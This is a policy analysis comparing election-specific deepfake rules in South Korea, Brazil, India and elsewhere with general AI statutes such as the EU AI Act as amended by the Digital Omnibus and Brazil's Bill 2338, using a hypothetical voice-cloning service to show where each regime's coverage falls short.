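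Under South Korea's election law, a winner whom a court fines 1 million won or more for an election offence loses the seat. The minimum fine for breaking the deepfake ban is ten times that amount, so any winning candidate convicted and fined under it would lose office. This makes the ban a much stronger deterrent to candidates than the figures in the table suggest. The risk of losing a seat does not deter an anonymous supporter, and the candidate faces no penalty for the supporter's video unless prosecutors can connect the two.

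Regulators can revoke the licences of broadcasters and banks, but they seldom do, because viewers would lose a channel and customers would have to move their money. For a social network or an AI developer that needs no licence, the closest equivalent is blocking the service, which also harms users. Fines linked to revenue are probably the most useful penalty for large companies, because a regulator can set them high enough to hurt the company without shutting down its service.

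### What enforcement counts can show

Regulators usually report how many posts they acted on, and researchers often count court decisions. Neither number reveals whether voters were deceived less often.

Suppose that officials remove 500 of the 1,000 fakes in one election, each after 100 people have seen it. At the next election they remove 5,000 of 20,000, each after 10,000 people have seen it. Removals have risen tenfold, which would look like progress in a press release that gave only the totals. But 15,000 fakes now stay up instead of 500, and the removed fakes were viewed 50 million times instead of 50,000.

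A falling count of deleted videos is also hard to interpret. Campaigns may have stopped making fakes, moved them into group chats, or started making fakes that the software can't detect. If a detector wrongly flags genuine videos, deleting them raises the count while depriving voters of accurate information. Counts of court decisions also depend on who can afford to complain.

Better data would come from sampling the political posts voters see instead of relying on the cases officials find. Platforms could give independent researchers a random sample of political posts, weighted by views, and trained reviewers could investigate where each one came from. This would show what share of the political material people see is deceptive, including fakes that nobody reported. Platforms could also publish, for each post they remove, how many people had seen it, how long removal took, and whether an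 appeal succeeded.

Some of this work can be done without a regulator. *Drowning in AI Slop* audited 10,722 posts and found that platforms in the EU were labelling a growing share of AI content, with a sharp rise on YouTube. Such audits are useful for measuring compliance, but the labelling experiments show that more labels don't necessarily reduce false beliefs.

Measuring belief requires surveys. Researchers could ask a random sample of voters whether they believe a claim from a widely shared fake, and whether they believe a similar invented claim that never circulated. Some people will agree with almost any claim, so the difference between the two rates of belief gives a rough estimate of the fake's effect.

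South Korea's ban on realistic AI campaign material began on 5 March 2026, so researchers could test its effect by comparing how often voters saw such material in the weeks before and after that day. Campaigning grows as a vote approaches, which could hide a real improvement. Researchers could account for this by also tracking misleading videos made without AI, which the ban doesn't cover. If AI fakes fell relative to those videos, the ban probably reduced them. If both kinds grew at the same pace, the thousands of deletion requests probably achieved little.

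## What do general AI laws cover that sector rules miss?

A sector rule applies to people who do a particular thing, such as running a campaign or lending money. Most of the differences in coverage arise because a general AI statute can also put duties on the company that built the AI system, whatever its customers do with it.

The EU AI Act is the most developed example of a general AI law, but older descriptions of it are now partly out of date. According to the law firm COBALT, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed some duties and added others.

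### What the EU AI Act requires of developers

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models have no close equivalent in any of the sector rules. These models can perform many tasks competently, and include the language models behind chatbots. Since August 2025, a company that releases one in the EU has had to document how it trained and tested the model, publish a summary of the training data and adopt a policy for respecting copyright.

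The company must also explain the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that build it into their own products. EU law entitles every such business to this information, whereas a small Indian bank would have to negotiate for it. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence and publish its parameters don't have to produce either set of documents, unless the model is one of the most powerful.

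The AI Act treats the most powerful models as carrying "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them by trying to make them fail, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from hackers, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Serious incidents include those that lead to a death, severe disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights law. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can evaluate such a model itself and have it withdrawn from the market, while an election commission has no similar powers.

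Since 2 August 2026, companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text have also had to mark the output so that software can detect that it is synthetic. Systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell the people who see or hear it that it is artificial, though satire and fiction need only a discreet notice.

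The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban that took effect on 2 December. Companies may not offer systems designed to make realistic sexual material of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual material involving children. The ban also covers a general tool if users can easily and repeatedly get such material from it and the company lacks reasonable safeguards.

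Rules for high-risk uses will have the widest effect on ordinary life, but most don't apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, use suitable training data, keep records and allow human oversight. These duties start in December 2027 for uses like hiring.

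A large exception covers older products. A company that sells a hiring system before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Software companies update their products often, so the exception may shrink quickly, but it also gives them a reason to rush products out in 2027.

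The Act divides supervision among several authorities. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI inside the largest platforms. Financial supervisors oversee banks' high-risk AI, and national authorities cover most of the rest. Making a complaint is still simpler than this division suggests, because every use within the Act's scope falls under some authority.

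### Brazil's Bill 2338 beside it

Brazil's bill sorts uses by risk, as the European model does, but gives more attention to the rights of people affected by AI. They could ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's decision, contest it and have a human review it. The table uses the Senate's text, which the Chamber of Deputies may still change. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) shows that Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the Chamber's version, was still promoting it in August.

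| Duty | EU AI Act in December 2026 | Brazil's Bill 2338, Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025; older models have until August 2027 | Developers document the system and assess its risks before release |
| Marking synthetic content at source | In force | Developers include an identifier of the content's origin |
| Reporting serious incidents | In force for the most powerful models; later for high-risk systems | Companies report serious incidents to the authority |
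| High-risk uses | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Impact assessments, plus rights to explanation and human review |
| Who is responsible | AI Office, financial supervisors and national authorities | Sector regulators in their own fields; the data protection authority, ANPD, coordinates and covers everything else |

The last row may matter most to someone like the rejected job applicant. Brazil's electoral court would keep its rules and the central bank would still regulate banks, but hiring has no regulator of its own, so ANPD would regulate it.

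### One voice-cloning service, five uses

Suppose a country has no general AI statute but has copied strong sector rules: Brazil's campaign rules, the American consent rule for artificial voices in phone calls, Britain's broadcasting code and India's draft guidance for banks. A local company sells a service that copies a voice from a 30-second recording and reads out whatever the customer types. The service has 200,000 users a month. The table shows who could act under the sector rules and what the EU AI Act would add.

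| Use | Against the user | Against the developer | What the EU AI Act would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign advert | Electoral court | Electoral court, only if the service significantly affects the election | Marked audio; the campaign must disclose the deepfake |
| Fraudulent call | Telecoms regulator; police | No regulator | Marked audio, which the victim can't hear |
| Broadcast programme | Broadcasting authority | No regulator | Marked audio; the station must disclose the deepfake |
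| Job interview | No regulator | No regulator | Applicants must learn that they are talking to AI; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Private harassment | Police, if it is a crime | No regulator | A ban on offering the tool without safeguards, if the recordings are sexual |

In the campaign advert, a candidate's team makes a rival appear to admit taking bribes. The electoral court can order the advert's removal, fine the team and, in a serious case, cancel the candidate's registration. The voice company is too small to be required to file a full compliance plan. The court might demand a simplified plan, but the recording would already have spread.

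A fraudster copies a young man's voice from an online video and phones his mother to ask for money for a hospital bill. The call is illegal because she never agreed to receive an artificial voice, and the telecom regulator can try to trace it through the phone companies. The banking supervisor can ask whether her bank should have stopped the payment. Neither agency has authority over the company that supplied the voice-cloning software. The software company in the fake Biden calls also went unpenalized. Marking the audio as AI-generated would do little for the mother, because her phone doesn't check for marks and a phone line may well destroy them. The marks could help investigators if they obtained the original file.

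Sector rules handle the broadcast case best. In that case, a documentary plays a dead general's voice confessing to a massacre in words he never spoke. The broadcasting code already forbids misleading viewers about something so important, and the authority can easily find the station. Disclosure under the AI Act would add some protection, but much less than the code does.

The reverse is true of the job interview. An employer connects the voice service to a chatbot and interviews applicants in the voice of its head of recruitment, who has agreed to this. One applicant talks to it for 20 minutes, thinking she is speaking to him, and is rejected based on a score. No sector regulator has a rule about any of this. The EU's AI Act already requires the company that supplies the interviewer to design it so that she learns it is AI. But its duties on the scoring haven't started, so for now the Act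 gives her little help in challenging her score, even if she knows a machine interviewed her.

In the last case, a man copies his former partner's voice, makes sexual recordings and sends them to her relatives in a private chat. He isn't campaigning, broadcasting or making phone calls, so only the police can act against him. The AI Act exempts purely personal use of AI, so it doesn't cover him, but it does cover the company. Since 2 December, the company has needed reasonable safeguards against such recordings, like filters that refuse sexual text. If he had made her voice insult her relatives, that requirement wouldn't apply, and the company would only have to mark the audio as AI-generated.

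The Act's heaviest duties probably wouldn't apply to this company. Its model only copies voices, so it isn't general-purpose, and nobody would have to test it for wider risks or report incidents to the AI Office. So a general law also has thresholds that a harmful tool can fall below.

### The gaps this exposes

The most obvious gap is that hiring, school assessment and private life have no regulator with a reason to write AI rules, as an election commission has for elections. Regulators in other fields can't extend their powers to cover them. The next gap is the developer. In four of the five cases, no sector rule covers the voice company, so regulators have to pursue its customers one at a time.

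Sector rules can also stop applying between elections. If a rival party released the bribery recording a year before the vote, rules like the Philippine commission's would not apply, even though the recording could damage the politician's reputation just as much. A requirement to mark AI-generated content at its source applies regardless of the election calendar.

Under sector rules alone, people who suffer harm may have nowhere to complain. In the EU, anyone who thinks a company has broken the AI Act can complain to the national authority, and the AI Office can investigate in response to a complaint. Complaining doesn't guarantee an investigation or bring compensation, and the process can be slow. If a national authority asks the AI Office to take up a case, the Office has four months to say whether it will. Indian platforms, by contrast, have two hours to act on a complaint of impersonation.

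Definitions of synthetic content also differ. If a campaign posted a realistic AI photograph of an invented pensioner crying over an unpaid bill a month before a vote, it would probably be committing a crime in South Korea, while in Brazil and India it would only have to label the picture. The EU's definition of a deepfake covers only content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events, so the campaign might not have to disclose anything there, though the image generator's provider would have to mark the file.

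A general law doesn't necessarily remove these conflicts. South Korea kept the separate definition in its election law after passing its AI Basic Act. A company that sells one image generator in all these countries has to meet several standards either way, but a single duty to mark all output is probably easier to build into software than a test of how realistic each picture looks.

### What general laws lack

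The AI Act has no pre-election blackout, so a campaign could publish a properly disclosed deepfake of a rival the night before a vote without breaching the Act. Brazil's blackout would forbid this. The Act also doesn't stop an ordinary chatbot from recommending a candidate, although systems designed to influence votes will count as high-risk from December 2027. It makes sense to leave these matters to an election body, which knows the election dates and receives the complaints.

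The Act also regulates AI systems rather than individual posts, so an authority can use it to order the voice company to fix its tool, but needs other laws to have the bribery recording deleted.

General laws also depend on technical details that take years to agree on. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties are broad, and companies are meant to rely on technical standards for how to meet them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission requested those standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and then a new one in August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still writing the rest.

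There is also disagreement over whether the delay solved anything. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and gave the EU more time. The new ban on sexual deepfakes is a substantive change, but her criticism fits the high-risk rules fairly well, since most of the same duties will still apply later. In ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the public policy scholar Philip Haynes attributes the changes to a growing political debate about balancing innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

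The Omnibus also moved part of the Act back towards sector law, while keeping the general standards. AI in machinery will now follow the EU's machinery rules, which must contain equivalent AI requirements by August 2028. For other products, the Commission can reduce the Act's duties where product safety law already protects people equally well.

### What older laws already cover

Data protection law is the most important of the general laws that predate AI, because it can reach developers in any sector. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, so the voice company needs a lawful reason to copy it. Italy's data protection authority used data protection law to restrict ChatGPT for about a month over privacy concerns in March 2023, more than a year before the EU had its AI Act. In July 2024 Brazil's ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' posts to train AI, and it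 lifted the order in August after the company promised changes.

This fills much of the developer gap, but only where someone's personal data is involved, and the invented pensioner has none. Data protection law also usually exempts purely private use, so it wouldn't apply to the man with the recordings. A committee of Brazil's Chamber has approved a bill that would expressly apply data protection rules to data used by AI systems (Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*). The bill would probably change little for personal data, which existing law covers whatever the technology.

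Criminal law is the natural way to deal with the fraudster and the former partner. Since April 2025, Brazil has increased the penalty for psychological violence against women by half if the offender uses AI to alter the victim's image or voice. This fits the harassment case better than anything in the AI Act, but it punishes only the offender and does not change the tool he used.

Consumer law helps people who buy or use a service. A Brazilian bill on AI consumers' rights would add human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese. But a job applicant isn't obviously a consumer of the employer's software, so even this bill might not protect her. The European Commission defends the AI Act on similar grounds, saying that existing law gives some protection but that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision,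 which makes unfair treatment hard to prove.

### The academic debate

The case for relying on existing fields of law is older than generative AI. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the American judge Frank Easterbrook compared internet law to a course on horses. Such a course could collect cases about horse sales, kicks and races, but students would learn more by studying the law of contracts and injuries in general. On this view the cloned voice is incidental, so people who understand fraud should deal with a fraudulent phone call that uses one, and people who understand journalism should deal with a misleading documentary that does.

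Lawrence Lessig replied in 1999, in *The Law of the Horse: What Cyberlaw Might Teach*, that the design of software controls what people can do online, so lawmakers can change behaviour by regulating the design. A duty to mark synthetic audio regulates design in this way, and it takes effect before anyone has committed fraud, whereas Easterbrook's approach mostly applies after the harm.

Others have argued for a specialised agency. Matthew Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) proposed an agency to certify AI systems as safe, with limited liability for certified systems and strict liability for the rest. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) called for a body that could keep the most dangerous algorithms off the market until it approved them, as regulators do with medicines. The comparison with medicines is weaker for a voice cloner, because an agency could check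 the company's safeguards but not the intentions of its customers, and whether the tool is harmful depends on who uses it.

*Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), by Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer, makes a similar objection. It argues that risk rules should attach mainly to specific high-risk applications, because the developer of a general model would otherwise have to foresee every possible use. It still supports some duties for developers, including on transparency and on discrimination in training data. The EU adopted a similar division, but it also requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks across the whole Union.

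Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposed a mixed system in *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation* (2023). Existing agencies would keep their fields, and a single statute would give them all new powers to demand information about important algorithms and set rules for them. This would help the banking supervisor that can't see inside a supplier's model. It would help the job applicant less unless an agency already handled hiring, so the Brazilian bill usefully gives ANPD the areas that no other regulator covers.

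A general law can also weaken specific rules. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that the EU's harmonised rules could prevent member states from adopting stricter AI policies. The final Act expressly allows other national transparency duties on people who use AI, so a country could require larger labels on campaign deepfakes. It is less clear whether a country could ban labelled deepfakes before a vote, as Brazil does, because a company could argue that the Act already permits them.
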